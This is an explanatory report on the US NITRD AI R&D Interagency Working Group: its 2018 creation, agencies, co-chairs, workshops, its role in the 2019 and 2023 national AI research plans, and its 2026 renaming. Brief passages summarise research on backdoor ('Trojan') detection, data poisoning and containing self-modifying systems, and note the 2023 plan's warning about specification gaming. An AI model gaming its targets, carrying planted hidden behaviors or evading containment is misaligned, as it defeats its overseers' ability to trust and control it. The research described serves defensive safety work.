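# The NITRD AI R&amp;D Interagency Working Group: creation, membership and work

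## What is the working group, and why was it created?

The AI R&D Interagency Working Group is a body of US government scientists and research managers who coordinate federal research and development (R&D) on artificial intelligence. It belongs to the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) Program, through which federal agencies coordinate their computing research under a 1991 law. Officials approved the group in June 2018, and 32 agencies take part. Since autumn 2026, its official name has been the Super Intelligence R&D Interagency Working Group, because a presidential order required agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence".

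The group's members mostly do staff work rather than make decisions. According to NITRD's website in March 2025, they gather information from AI experts, take on tasks from two committees close to the White House, and help produce the national AI research plan and its progress reports. They also report the agencies' AI spending under a common budget heading. These duties give the group no authority over anyone's research. The first national plan, written in 2016, left each agency to set its own research agenda within its mission and budget, and asked only that the overall portfolio fit the plan.

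### The bodies above and around it

The working group is near the bottom of a hierarchy with many levels, and several of the bodies above it have similar names and overlapping duties. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described most of them in its survey of federal AI bodies, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is at the top of the hierarchy. Congress created it in 1976 within the Executive Office of the President, and its staff advise the president on science and coordinate research programs across agencies. Its director also manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which was created by executive order in November 1993. The council's members are the president, the cabinet secretaries and the heads of agencies and White House offices with large scientific responsibilities.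 These members rarely have time for the details of a research program, so the NSTC works through committees, which oversee subcommittees and working groups.

The Select Committee on AI is the most senior NSTC committee concerned only with AI. Its members run the government's main research agencies or hold posts of similar rank, and they advise the White House on AI research priorities across agencies. Below it, the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence (the MLAI Subcommittee) carries out its decisions, but GAO lists the subcommittee as formally reporting to a different NSTC committee, the Committee on Technology.

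The NITRD Subcommittee is older than either and has a wider scope, bringing together the agencies that fund research on computing and networks, of which AI is one part. Each of its working groups covers a single topic. A permanent staff office, the National Coordination Office (NCO), supports the subcommittee and its working groups and publishes their documents. In 2016 the NCO's director was also one of the subcommittee's two co-chairs.

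### From a recommendation in 2016 to a decision in 2018

The idea of the working group dates from the last year of the Obama administration. On 3 May 2016 the White House announced the new MLAI Subcommittee, which on 15 June directed the NITRD Subcommittee to produce a national plan for AI research. Several of NITRD's working groups touched on AI, but none focused mainly on AI research across agencies, so NITRD formed a temporary Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. Its co-chairs were Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Jason Matheny, director of the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA.

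The task force's work appeared in October as the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). The plan gave two reasons for coordinating. First, the government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research in 2015, and agencies could get more out of such spending by planning together. Second, companies were likely to neglect some important research because its benefits would go to the public at large and could not be turned into near-term profit. Federal money would do the most good in those areas, but only if someone knew what each agency was already funding.

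The plan closes with two recommendations, one on coordination and one for a study of the AI research workforce. Under the first, agencies should work through NITRD to develop an "implementation framework", a shared way of planning research and tracking progress that respects each agency's priorities, legal powers and budget. The task force ended that recommendation with the cautious suggestion that led to the working group, which was that NITRD "should consider forming an interagency working group focused on AI", in coordination with its existing groups. It did not specify who should sit on such a group or to whom it should report.

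No one acted on it for some twenty months, and by then there was a new administration. On 10 May 2018 the White House held a summit on AI with more than 100 officials, academics and business leaders, where Michael Kratsios, then the president's deputy assistant for technology policy, announced the Select Committee on AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)'s *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018) records an argument for the committee close to the task force's, that agencies were spending billions of dollars a year on AI and related technologies and would need to coordinate more to get a better return. OSTP, the NSF and the defense research agency DARPA were to chair the committee. Its duties included setting up structures for planning and coordinating AI research.

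The working group was one of the first of those structures. NITRD's founding notice records that OSTP and the Select Committee approved the group on 27 June 2018, implementing a recommendation of the 2016 plan. GAO dates the group to July 2018, but NITRD's notice is more specific and comes from the program itself, so June is the better date. *Here's What the White House's AI Committee Will Focus On*, a Defense One report on the Select Committee's first meeting, mistakenly says that the committee created both the MLAI Subcommittee and the NITRD Subcommittee that day. Both subcommittees already existed in 2016. Only the working group and a changed role for the MLAI Subcommittee were new in June 2018.

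Despite the gap, some officials held relevant posts under both administrations. Matheny, who had co-chaired the task force, was a member of the Select Committee that approved the group. James Kurose, a co-chair of the NITRD Subcommittee in 2016, was OSTP's assistant director for AI and a leader of the MLAI Subcommittee by 2018. Their presence may help explain how a tentative recommendation from the previous administration survived.

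### Two lines of reporting

NITRD announced that the working group would report to both the NITRD Subcommittee and the "recently reconstituted" MLAI Subcommittee, which would serve as the Select Committee's implementation arm. OSTP and the co-chairs of the NITRD Subcommittee jointly recruited its first two co-chairs, one from NSF and one from IARPA.

NITRD did not explain why the group needed two reporting lines, but a likely reason is that the two subcommittees offered different things. The NITRD Subcommittee already had a staff office, a budget-reporting system and years of practice in running working groups. The MLAI Subcommittee was connected to the Select Committee, and so to the White House's current priorities for AI research. The group might have had little to do with those priorities under NITRD alone, and would have had to find its own staff if only the MLAI Subcommittee had overseen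 it.

The division of labor is clearest in *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, a set of 2019 slides by Parker, who was by then OSTP's assistant director for AI. Parker described the MLAI Subcommittee as senior federal leaders with authority over AI research budgets. She described the working group as AI experts from across the agencies who formed a "community of practice", a network in which people who do similar work share what they know.

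A year earlier, in the summary of the May 2018 summit, OSTP had used the same phrase for the MLAI Subcommittee, which was to continue as the community of practice for federal AI researchers. It seems that officials filled the reconstituted subcommittee with people who could commit money, and that the exchange among experts moved down to the new working group. If so, the working group was a place for technical advice and drafting from the beginning. Its members could identify a gap in the government's research, but to move funds into it they had to persuade the officials on the subcommittee or their superiors at their own agencies.

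### What the National AI Initiative Act changed

Until 2021 this arrangement rested on executive decisions that a later president could have reversed. Congress put part of it into law with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defense bill. The Act's provisions are now in the United States Code under *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020).

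Under the Act the OSTP director must "establish or designate" an interagency committee, acting through the NSTC, to coordinate federal AI programs. The director co-chairs it with a representative of the Department of Commerce, the NSF or the Department of Energy, in yearly rotation. The committee has these duties:

- It must develop a strategic plan for AI within two years of 1 January 2021 and update it at least every three years. The plan has to contain goals, priorities and metrics for judging the agencies' work.
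- It must propose a coordinated budget for the whole initiative each year, as part of the president's budget request.
- It must report to Congress on that budget within 90 days of the request, starting with fiscal year 2022.

The White House expanded the existing Select Committee, made it permanent and gave it the role that the Act describes, according to *White House Launches National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office*. One effect was that DARPA, a founding co-chair in 2018, is not among the agencies that can hold the rotating chair position.

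The duty to plan was the larger change for the working group, since its members help write the plans. The White House had voluntarily updated the 2016 plan once, in 2019, but from 2021 the law set a timetable. The next plan came out in May 2023, about four months after the two-year deadline. Counting three years from then, another update was due in May 2026.

The Act also required a National AI Initiative Office within OSTP. Its director gives the interagency committee technical and administrative support, acts as the government's point of contact on AI for agencies, companies and universities, and conducts public outreach. Agencies can lend the office much of its staff. OSTP set up the office in January 2021, which gave the working group another source of instructions. According to NITRD's website as of March 2025, the Initiative Office and the NITRD Subcommittee together direct the group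 to coordinate federal investment in AI research.

The Act's provisions on the interagency committee and the Initiative Office mention neither the working group nor NITRD. The legal duties belong to the committee and to OSTP, and the working group does this work only because higher officials delegate it. OSTP could give the same work to someone else without breaking the Act.

### The new name, and what still operates

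In March 2025 NITRD still described the working group much as its founders had, as a body that coordinated federal AI research, carried out tasks for the Select Committee and the MLAI Subcommittee, and helped to advance the mission of the Initiative Office. By 28 October 2026 NITRD had rewritten this description. The group was now called the Super Intelligence R&D Interagency Working Group and still had 32 agencies, but the description no longer mentioned the Select Committee, the MLAI Subcommittee or the Initiative Office.

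The name comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Trump had suggested the new term at the United Nations General Assembly, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and had then put it to a vote among his social media followers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" in letters, reports, websites and other documents that are not statutes, as far as the law permits. Older documents can stay as they are (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), so the earlier strategic plans keep their titles.

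The order defines "super intelligence" using the 2020 Act's definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people have set. A weather-prediction model can therefore count as "super intelligence", although researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. The working group's new title does not mean that its members have turned to more advanced systems. Kratsios, now the president's science adviser, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress to consider. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found the old and new terms side by side on the websites of the State and Energy departments in early December.

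However, the order does not explain why the committees are missing. A change of vocabulary would have turned "Select Committee on AI" into "Select Committee on SI" rather than removing it. NITRD may have cut the references because the committees had stopped giving the group work, or because someone wanted a shorter page. The deletion alone is weak evidence for either explanation.

GAO published the latest official account of these bodies in September 2025. It lists the Select Committee, the MLAI Subcommittee, the working group and the Initiative Office among ten groups that "are to have a role" in federal AI efforts. That wording is suitably cautious, because GAO's staff worked mainly from laws, executive orders, charters and websites, which establish what a body is supposed to do but not whether it meets. OSTP officials, who would know whether the groups meet, declined to be interviewed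 but sent written comments on the findings.

There is even less evidence from 2026 about whether the Select Committee is active. In January the House Science Committee held a hearing to prepare for renewing the 2020 Act, with Kratsios as the only witness. The committee's background paper for the hearing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), treats OSTP itself as the coordinator of the national initiative and notes that the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan gave OSTP the lead on the next strategic plan. Both points are equally consistent with a Select Committee that works out of public view and with one that exists only formally.

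No public document shows that the Select Committee, the MLAI Subcommittee or the Initiative Office was at work in 2026, or that OSTP has closed any of them, so it is not known whether they still operate. By law, the initiative runs until 1 January 2031 unless Congress changes the date, and until then the OSTP director must maintain an interagency committee and an Initiative Office. The director may designate existing bodies for both roles, so the Select Committee could lapse without any breach of the Act if another NSTC committee took over its duties. The Act's provisions on coordination do not similarly protect the MLAI Subcommittee, to which the working group has reported since 2018.

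## Who takes part, and how do they coordinate?

NITRD's page on the working group does not name its 32 agencies. The fullest public list is in the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), an annual report to Congress on computing research. The list has 23 entries, several of which are departments with their participating offices in brackets. Counting every office separately gives 41 bodies, or 33 if the Air Force and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) are each treated as one agency. NITRD may have counted in roughly this second way, but it has not explained how it reached 32.

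The figure may also be out of date, because NITRD left it unchanged on the October 2026 page. By then, two agencies on the 2024 list, the US Agency for International Development and the Office of Personnel Management, were missing from the program-wide list in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). Either other agencies had replaced them in the working group or NITRD had not updated the number.

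The agencies take part for different reasons. NSF, NIH, the Energy Department's Office of Science and the Agriculture Department's National Institute of Food and Agriculture fund research, much of it at universities. Other agencies mainly want AI that helps with their own work. The Patent and Trademark Office, for instance, has been developing tools that help its examiners find earlier inventions, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 IWG Priorities and Associated Programs/Activities* (2024), an appendix to the 2024 supplement. Fifteen of the 41 bodies are military, including DARPA and seven parts of the Air Force. IARPA and the FBI also take part.

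Agencies can take part in the NITRD Program or report AI spending without belonging to the working group. The program is much wider, with more than 100 member and participating agencies in 2024 by the council's count, although the May 2026 list has only 49 bodies. The Treasury and the Food and Drug Administration, among others, report AI research budgets through NITRD but are not on the working group's list. The Department of Veterans Affairs was not on the list in 2024 either, even though it reported AI spending and had seats on both subcommittees to which the group reports, the NITRD Subcommittee and the MLAI Subcommittee. Conversely, IARPA and the State Department were on the list but reported no AI budget. The figure of 32 is therefore a poor guide to how many agencies pay for AI research.

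### The co-chairs and the technical coordinator

Each NITRD working group has co-chairs from its member agencies, who take turns in the role and plan the group's activities. NITRD's founding notice and website list the AI group's co-chairs, as do documents such as the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). In the table, NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.

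| Date | Co-chairs |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | Henry Kautz (NSF), Jeff Alstott (IARPA) |
| May 2023 | Steven Lee (Energy), Michael Littman (NSF), Craig Schlenoff (NIST) |
| April 2024 | John Garofolo (NIST), Steven Lee (Energy), Michael Littman (NSF) |
| March 2025 | Steven Lee (Energy), Michael Littman (NSF), Nikunj Oza (NASA) |
| October 2026 | Officials of Energy, NASA, NSF and NIST |

NSF had a co-chair on all five dates. IARPA, the only intelligence body to have a co-chair on any of them, no longer had one by May 2023. Every co-chair on the later dates came from a civilian agency, although more than a third of the bodies on the 2024 list are military. NITRD has given no reason. One possible reason is that civilian agencies find it easier to lead work that ends in public documents.

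The co-chairs also tend to be specialists rather than heads of large organizations. The National Science and Technology Council's *AI Research and Development Progress Report 2020–2024* lists Lee as a program manager in applied mathematics and Garofolo as a senior advisor on analytics programs. By contrast, the co-chairs of the MLAI Subcommittee in 2023 included an NSF assistant director, who ran one of that agency's main divisions. This difference fits the division of labor that Parker described in 2019. One co-chair, Schlenoff, had risen by 2024 to direct the National Coordination Office (NCO) and co-chair the NITRD Subcommittee.

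The co-chairs all have other jobs, so the NCO provides much of the group's continuity. It supplies working groups with technical expertise, planning and coordination, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2019 Budget* (2018). Faisal D'Souza was its technical coordinator for the AI group for years, and was already on the NCO's staff when he attended the group's 2019 cybersecurity workshop.

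In 2023 and 2024 D'Souza was also executive secretary of the MLAI Subcommittee, which assigned tasks to the working group. Having the same person support both bodies probably made it easier to pass on requests and drafts, but it also made the link between them depend heavily on one official. NITRD's October 2026 page lists four co-chairs but no technical coordinator.

### What the group can and cannot do

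NITRD working groups coordinate mainly through meetings. The National Science and Technology Council's 2024 supplement describes monthly coordination meetings, annual planning meetings and the drafting of technical strategic plans. According to the 2018 edition, groups should also keep a forward-looking work plan, recruit widely and ask agencies for feedback. The co-chairs of all the groups also meet to exchange information, every quarter according to a NITRD (2024) newsletter.

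Coordination starts with members telling one another what their agencies are funding. The appendix to the 2024 supplement gives an idea of the result, as it sorts the agencies' AI programs under the nine priorities of the 2023 national plan. Under safety and security, for example, it includes:

- DARPA research on hybrid AI algorithms that could make autonomous systems more trustworthy
- NIST work on standards and test beds for the security of machine learning
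- an NSF program to plan facilities for testing new AI methods in real-world settings

An official designing a new program can use such an inventory to find out who already works on the subject, and a priority with few entries might point to a gap. But the entries are about a sentence long and don't include budgets, so nobody could tell from them alone whether two programs duplicate each other or how serious a gap is. Members would have to work that out in conversation, which is presumably what the monthly meetings are for.

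Agencies that find a common interest can then run joint projects. IARPA and NIST have worked together on detecting Trojans, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in an AI system. Two branches of the Energy Department joined NASA and NSF in funding a National Academies study of the scientific uses and limits of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT.

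The 2024 supplement lists more than two dozen items like these under the working group's "key coordination activities", but some involve only one federal department or agency. Two are internal bodies of the Department of Health and Human Services, and another is the Patent and Trademark Office's own talks with its foreign counterparts. The National AI Research Institutes, a network of university-based centers, appear twice with the same description. The list looks like a compilation of what agencies sent in, so it is weak evidence that the working group started any particular project.

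The group can also seek outside advice by holding workshops or inviting written comments from the public. It cannot award grants, set an agency's budget or bind its members. NITRD does not state these limits explicitly, but neither the 2018 nor the 2024 description gives working groups any such power, and both leave investment decisions with the agencies.

Even for joint programs, each agency requests money in its own budget. For the National AI Research Institutes, NSF requested $61.9 million of the $72.3 million planned for fiscal year 2025, and the Defense, Education and Agriculture departments requested the rest.

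### The 2019 workshops

Apart from the national plans and progress reports, the group's best-documented work is a workshop on AI and cybersecurity held in College Park, Maryland, on 4–6 June 2019. NITRD's event page, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Workshop*, lists the NITRD Subcommittee as organizer, in collaboration with the MLAI Subcommittee. The detailed workshop report instead credits the AI and cybersecurity working groups. The working groups most likely organized the event on behalf of the subcommittees.

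Vanderbilt University's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Workshop* (2020), a grant report to the Army, describes the three-day event. It lists 67 attendees from government, universities and companies, including Kautz and Alstott. The chairs, John Launchbury of the technology company Galois and Patrick McDaniel of Pennsylvania State University, both came from outside government. After an invited talk, participants split into groups of six to eight, discussed the needs and opportunities in an assigned topic, and drafted that part of the report. They had a rough draft of the full report by the end of the event and revised it over the following months. A member agency, the Army Research Office, supported the travel of participants from outside government through a grant to Vanderbilt.

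Two reports followed. The subcommittees issued a summary, NITRD's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2020), in March, and the two working groups issued the detailed version in June. Both distinguish securing AI systems from using AI to defend other computers.

The participants argued that an AI system which perceives, learns, decides and acts has different security weaknesses at each stage. An attacker can corrupt the training of the part that perceives, while the part that makes decisions is open to ordinary hacking. A mistake in perception can also cause a sound decision-making component to do the wrong thing. The participants therefore wanted methods for verifying components separately and in combination. They warned that logical proof would not be enough, because every component has to deal with noise and uncertainty.

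The participants were more hopeful about using AI for defense. AI systems could monitor networks, find flaws in code and write patches in seconds rather than days or weeks, and might in principle counter an attack in progress. The participants thought this could change the uneven balance between attackers and defenders. But they also thought no one should deploy such systems without understanding what the systems' actions might lead to. They called for shared test beds and datasets, and for more education and training.

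These conclusions are sensible but very broad. The reports' main recommendation is substantial research investment in both fields, and the detailed report excludes any "prescriptive task list", on the grounds that a real plan would take many organizations years of work. NITRD had announced beforehand that the two subcommittees might use the results to develop joint recommendations on federal research priorities, and McDaniel briefed both in July 2019.

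NITRD's Wireless Spectrum R&D group ran the other workshop listed on the AI group's page, on AI and the wireless spectrum. It took place at the Griffiss Institute in Rome, New York, on 28–29 August 2019. The two groups' subjects overlap because machine learning can help radio systems share crowded frequencies, a use that NIST and other agencies have studied. NITRD lists the workshop among the AI group's coordinated activities but does not explain what the AI group contributed, so it is better evidence of contact between the groups than of the AI group's own work.

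### The Video and Image Analytics team

Video and Image Analytics was a separate NITRD working group in August 2018, but NITRD later described it as a team that reported to the AI group. By 2024, the government's computer vision experts used it to coordinate research on analyzing video and images. They discussed how to collect and label data, how to protect security and privacy, and the effects of using synthetic data.

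Seven agencies took part in 2024. Most had an interest in law enforcement or security: the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI, the National Institute of Justice and IARPA. The others were NIST, NSF and the Federal Highway Administration. The council's 2018 supplement had listed recognizing faces in video, for police and counterterrorism work, as an example of research that NITRD agencies coordinate. The team had its own three co-chairs in April 2024, but NITRD's October 2026 page on the AI group does not mention the team.

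### Where the public record stops

There is little public record of the monthly meetings, and the group's page has no agendas or minutes. A NITRD newsletter from about November 2024 reports that the co-chairs of all the working groups had just met to share news and discuss future projects. The latest dated activity on the AI group's page is a request for public comments on a new national plan, which opened on 29 April 2025 and closed a month later.

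The November 2024 edition of the annual supplement describes the working groups' members, priorities and joint activities in more than 30 pages. The May 2026 edition has no such chapter and covers only research subjects and budgets, so the 2024 edition has the latest public list of the AI group's members.

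## What part has the group played in the national AI research plans?

The working group helped write two of the three national AI research plans, the updates of 2019 and 2023. Both were published as reports of the Select Committee on AI, and neither cover names the group. The task force that suggested creating the group wrote the first plan, in 2016. The group's work on the 2019 update is the easiest to trace, because the White House announced the drafting assignment while the work was under way.

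### How the 2019 update came about

In August 2018 the administration told the Select Committee to refresh the 2016 plan, and the committee began by consulting the public. On 26 September the NCO issued a request for information on the committee's behalf, inviting written comments. NITRD's *Federal Register Notice* asked whether the plan needed revising and, if so, how. Commenters had one month to reply. Meanwhile, the agencies that fund or carry out AI research made their own assessments.

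NITRD posted 46 responses. They came from companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, from universities, from medical and scientific societies, and from a few individuals.

At its second meeting, on 30 November 2018, the Select Committee discussed a summary of the responses and how to track whether agencies were carrying out the plan. According to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018), the committee then gave instructions to the MLAI Subcommittee and to the five-month-old working group, whose job was to write the new version of the plan and propose a way of tracking it.

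The National Science and Technology Council's published update divides the work a little differently. It makes the MLAI Subcommittee responsible for "creating and maintaining" the plan. It describes the working group as coordinating programs, sharing expertise and reporting spending, and does not mention drafting. The two accounts are compatible if the subcommittee was responsible for the document and the working group wrote the text, which is the natural reading of the November statement. All three bodies reviewed the comments. Kratsios signed the covering letter on 21 June 2019, about eight months after the comment period closed.

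### What the comments changed

Nobody inside or outside government asked to remove any of the seven original strategies, so the drafters kept the 2016 text with minor edits and put new material in a shaded box at the start of each chapter. Their largest addition was an eighth strategy, on partnerships with companies, universities and other outside bodies. The National Science and Technology Council attributed this addition to the many respondents who wanted the government to work more closely with the private sector, where spending on AI had risen fast.

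Requests to change the nature of the plan were less successful. Some appear in an unsigned summary of 42 responses, *Trends in Responses to the RFI on the Update* (2020), from the files of the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress created in 2018. The summary dates from after the update, so it is not the one that the Select Committee discussed. It reduces each response to a few bullet points that give the direction of a request but not the argument for it.

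MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, wanted officials to replace the plan's broad ideals with specific outcomes, each with a lead agency. It also wanted the Select Committee to track progress regularly and the White House to check that agencies' budget requests supported the plan. The Software & Information Industry Association did not want the plan to dictate agencies' research. The drafters kept the 2016 position of leaving research agendas to the agencies, which was closer to the association's view.

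The Niskanen Center, a think tank, proposed a different eighth strategy, on legal and regulatory barriers to AI. The proposal was unlikely to be adopted because officials had deliberately limited the update to research.

Other respondents were more concerned with safety. OpenAI asked the government to prioritize investment in AI safety research. EPIC, a privacy organization, wanted humans to keep authority over AI systems and to be required to shut down any system they could no longer control. The plan already had a strategy on safety, so OpenAI's request was easier to accommodate than EPIC's, which was closer to regulation.

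### From seven strategies to nine

The plans have grown by addition. The first seven strategies date from 2016:

1. Long-term investment in AI research
2. Collaboration between people and AI systems
3. The ethical, legal and societal implications of AI
4. The safety and security of AI systems
5. Shared public datasets and environments for training and testing
6. Standards and benchmarks for measuring AI
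7. The needs of the AI research workforce
8. Public-private partnerships (added in 2019)
9. International collaboration in AI research (added in 2023)

The ninth strategy grew partly out of the eighth, which in 2019 had covered partnerships with allies as well as with companies and universities. The 2023 plan gave international work its own chapter. It called for joint research with like-minded countries, shared technical standards and more exchange of researchers, but also told agencies to weigh the risks of working with partners in countries that might not respect human rights. The 2019 update traced the eighth strategy to public comments, but the 2023 plan's introduction does not do so for the ninth.

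No one has removed a strategy, so the list now covers most of what a government could do to support AI research. The 2019 update also states that the strategies are not listed in order of importance. The plan therefore supports almost any AI program an agency already has, but gives the agency little help in choosing between two of them.

### Safety and security in the three plans

The fourth strategy has had the same title since 2016, but the research under it has changed. The 2016 task force began with four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe:

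- They often work in environments with too many possible states for anyone to test.
- A system that keeps learning after its release may behave in ways that are hard to predict.
- Programmers may fail to translate their goals into instructions, so that the system pursues the wrong goal.
- People respond to AI systems in different ways, which affects how safe the systems are.

To deal with these problems, the task force called for research on explaining AI decisions, earning users' trust, checking that systems meet their specifications and their users' needs, and resisting attacks. It added a paragraph on long-term safety, which was short but specific. It concerned systems that might one day rewrite much of their own software, or "recursive self-improvement". The National Science and Technology Council listed four things for researchers to develop:

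- systems that monitor whether their behavior still matches their designers' original goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- "value learning", in which a system infers what its users want
- value frameworks that a self-modifying system provably could not undo

The 2019 Update kept all of this and added a longer discussion of attacks. By then it was clearer that an attacker could use doctored inputs to make an AI system do the wrong thing, corrupt its training data so that it learned the wrong thing, or get it to reveal private information. The Update acknowledged that technical solutions "remain elusive". It called for algorithms with provable guarantees against whole classes of attackers, and for methods of evaluating and containing AI that would keep pace with its capabilities. IARPA and DARPA had recently announced three programs on such attacks.

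The 2023 plan replaced the chapter with a new one in two parts, on building safe AI and on securing it. Safety meant keeping a system from producing new harm, and security meant monitoring the system's integrity. The main question was now how much testing a system needs before it is deployed if its behavior varies and nobody can fully explain it. The plan called for testing methods that work on very large models, and for ways to check AI components both separately and as parts of larger systems. Only a few organizations can afford to build large models, so it also called for giving outside researchers the means to analyze them. On security, it recommended more research to support red teaming, in which trusted partners act as attackers, and better protection for the few software tools on which most AI development depends.

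The 2023 chapter is more direct than its predecessors about long-term dangers but gives researchers less to work on. In it, the National Science and Technology Council refers to "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. The council also warns of specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing the intended task. However, it omits the four research topics from 2016 and instead remarks that such risks are hard to quantify and need more research, although the part on security mentions a need to measure how well a system's goals align with people's.

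### Who wrote the 2023 plan

OSTP issued the request for information for this update in February 2022, and NITRD lists the request among the working group's coordinated activities. It drew more than 60 responses, most of which dealt with ethics or with safety and security. The updated plan came out in May 2023.

The plan names a writing team of 27 people. Ten worked at NIST, and no other agency had more than two people on the team. Only one person came from a military agency, the Missile Defense Agency. The team included all three of the working group's co-chairs and its technical coordinator, D'Souza. The plan does not specify how many of the other 23 belonged to the group, but one of them, Nikunj Oza of NASA, was a co-chair of the group by March 2025. Another, Elham Tabassi of NIST, was a co-chair of the MLAI Subcommittee. Four of the 27 had also worked on the 2016 plan.

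This list is the best evidence that the group's leaders wrote part of the plan rather than only commenting on it. It does not show who wrote which chapter or how much the senior officials changed before publication.

The cover names the Select Committee because the committee was responsible for the plan, whoever drafted it. The administration gave it that job in 2018, and since 2021 it has also had the planning duty set by the 2020 Act. The 2016 plan predates the Select Committee and has the NITRD Subcommittee on its cover. Another probable reason is that a plan in the name of the agencies' own leaders is more likely to influence those agencies than one from a group of program managers and technical experts.

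### How the 2023 plan measures success

The 2023 update ends with a page of the metrics that the 2020 Act requires. Three of the seven main measures concern the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. The full list is:

- federal investment in AI R&D
- federal investment in AI education and workforce development, including the number of scholarships, fellowships and traineeships
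- the number of AI programs that involve several agencies, and how many of those have partners outside the federal government
- investment in the NAIRR
- the number and diversity of the NAIRR's active users
- the number of datasets available through the NAIRR
- the number of federally supported testbeds in a NITRD inventory

This initial set was intended for agencies to use in progress reports every three years, with data from sources such as NITRD's annual budget supplement.

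These seven metrics mostly count money, programs and facilities rather than results. None deals with ethics or safety, even though most of the people who commented on the plan had raised one or the other. Agencies could therefore do well on all seven without making AI systems safer. The drafters may have settled for things they could count because the quality of research is hard to measure.

The NAIRR was still a proposal in May 2023, so its three metrics initially had nothing to measure. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, reports that the NAIRR has since supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, by NSF's count.

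### The attempt to replace it

The second Trump administration set out to replace the 2023 plan. On 29 April 2025 the NCO issued a request for information on behalf of OSTP, asking how to rewrite the plan so that the United States would remain the world leader in AI. The new plan was to cover the next three to five years and focus on research that only the federal government could do. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025) includes 332 responses, about seven times as many as in 2018.

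Officials also meant to consider the 10,068 responses to an earlier request, from February 2025, on the administration's broader AI Action Plan. NITRD lists both requests among the working group's coordinated activities, but OSTP led the development of the Action Plan, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper for a July hearing. NITRD issued both 2025 requests on behalf of OSTP, whereas the 2018 request was on behalf of the Select Committee.

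NITRD's page on the working group still listed no new plan on 28 October 2026, 17 months after the comment period closed. The update had been due that May, so it was five months late. The 2019 update was published about eight months after its comment period closed, and the 2023 update about 14 months after.

Two other documents from the summer of 2026 do not mention a new plan either. The House Science Committee's July paper discusses the Action Plan and the 2020 Act, and the Wilson Center's review covers progress on the Action Plan's 103 recommendations as of 27 August. Neither document is a survey of research plans, so the omissions are weak evidence on their own, but together with NITRD's page they suggest that OSTP had not published a successor.

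### What remains of the nine strategies

With no new plan, the best guide to current priorities is the AI section of the National Science and Technology Council's May 2026 budget supplement. It covers six focus areas in less than two pages and cites the Action Plan, not the 2023 strategic plan. But its text seems to be adapted from the 2023 plan. For example, its description of basic research lists almost the same AI abilities to improve (perception, representation, learning and reasoning) and adds planning.

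| 2023 strategy | Place in the May 2026 supplement |
|---|---|
| 1. Long-term research | Kept, as "targeted, high-impact investments" |
| 2. Human-AI collaboration | Kept, with the aim of raising productivity |
| 3. Ethical, legal and societal implications | No focus area |
| 4. Safety and security | Kept, as "security and resilience" |
| 5. Datasets and test environments | Kept, with open-weight models added |
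| 6. Standards and benchmarks | Kept |
| 7. Workforce | Mainly under a separate budget heading |
| 8. Public-private partnerships | Kept |
| 9. International collaboration | Part of the focus area on partnerships |

The clearest loss from the 2023 plan is its third strategy, which called for research on bias in AI systems, on how AI affects workplaces, and on whether review boards could steer researchers away from projects that risked harm without a clear benefit. Little of this remains, though the focus area on human-AI collaboration includes reducing the risks of AI, along with protecting "free speech and American values".

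The fourth strategy no longer includes the word "safety", but agencies are still funding research to make AI systems easier to interpret, control and steer, which is useful for safety as well as security. However, the supplement's AI section does not mention existential risk or self-modifying systems, the long-term concerns that had been in every plan since 2016.

Workforce development has its own heading, Education and Workforce, which covers all of computing, though some of that work remains under the AI heading. International collaboration is part of a broader item on partnerships, as it was in 2019. Its purpose is narrower than in 2023, when the goal was to build a global culture of trustworthy AI. International projects must now advance American security, competitiveness and influence.

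## How are federal AI research and spending reported?

Agencies report their AI research in occasional progress reports, which describe individual programs, and in annual budget tables, which show what each agency spends. The progress reports are organized by the strategies in the national plans, but the budget tables are organized by NITRD's own subject headings, so they don't show how much money goes to any one strategy, such as safety and security.

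### The two progress reports

OSTP released the first report, covering 2016–2019, on 20 November 2019. UC Davis' *Federal Progress Report on Advancing AI R&D* (2019) reproduces the announcement with a note from Henry Kautz, one of the working group's first co-chairs. Kautz wrote that NSF's computing directorate and his division within it "were deeply involved in creating this report". According to NITRD's official summary, *2016–2019 Progress Report*, the report presents research by strategy, then by sector, then by agency. It covers 23 agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Advancing AI R&D, OSTP Report Finds*.

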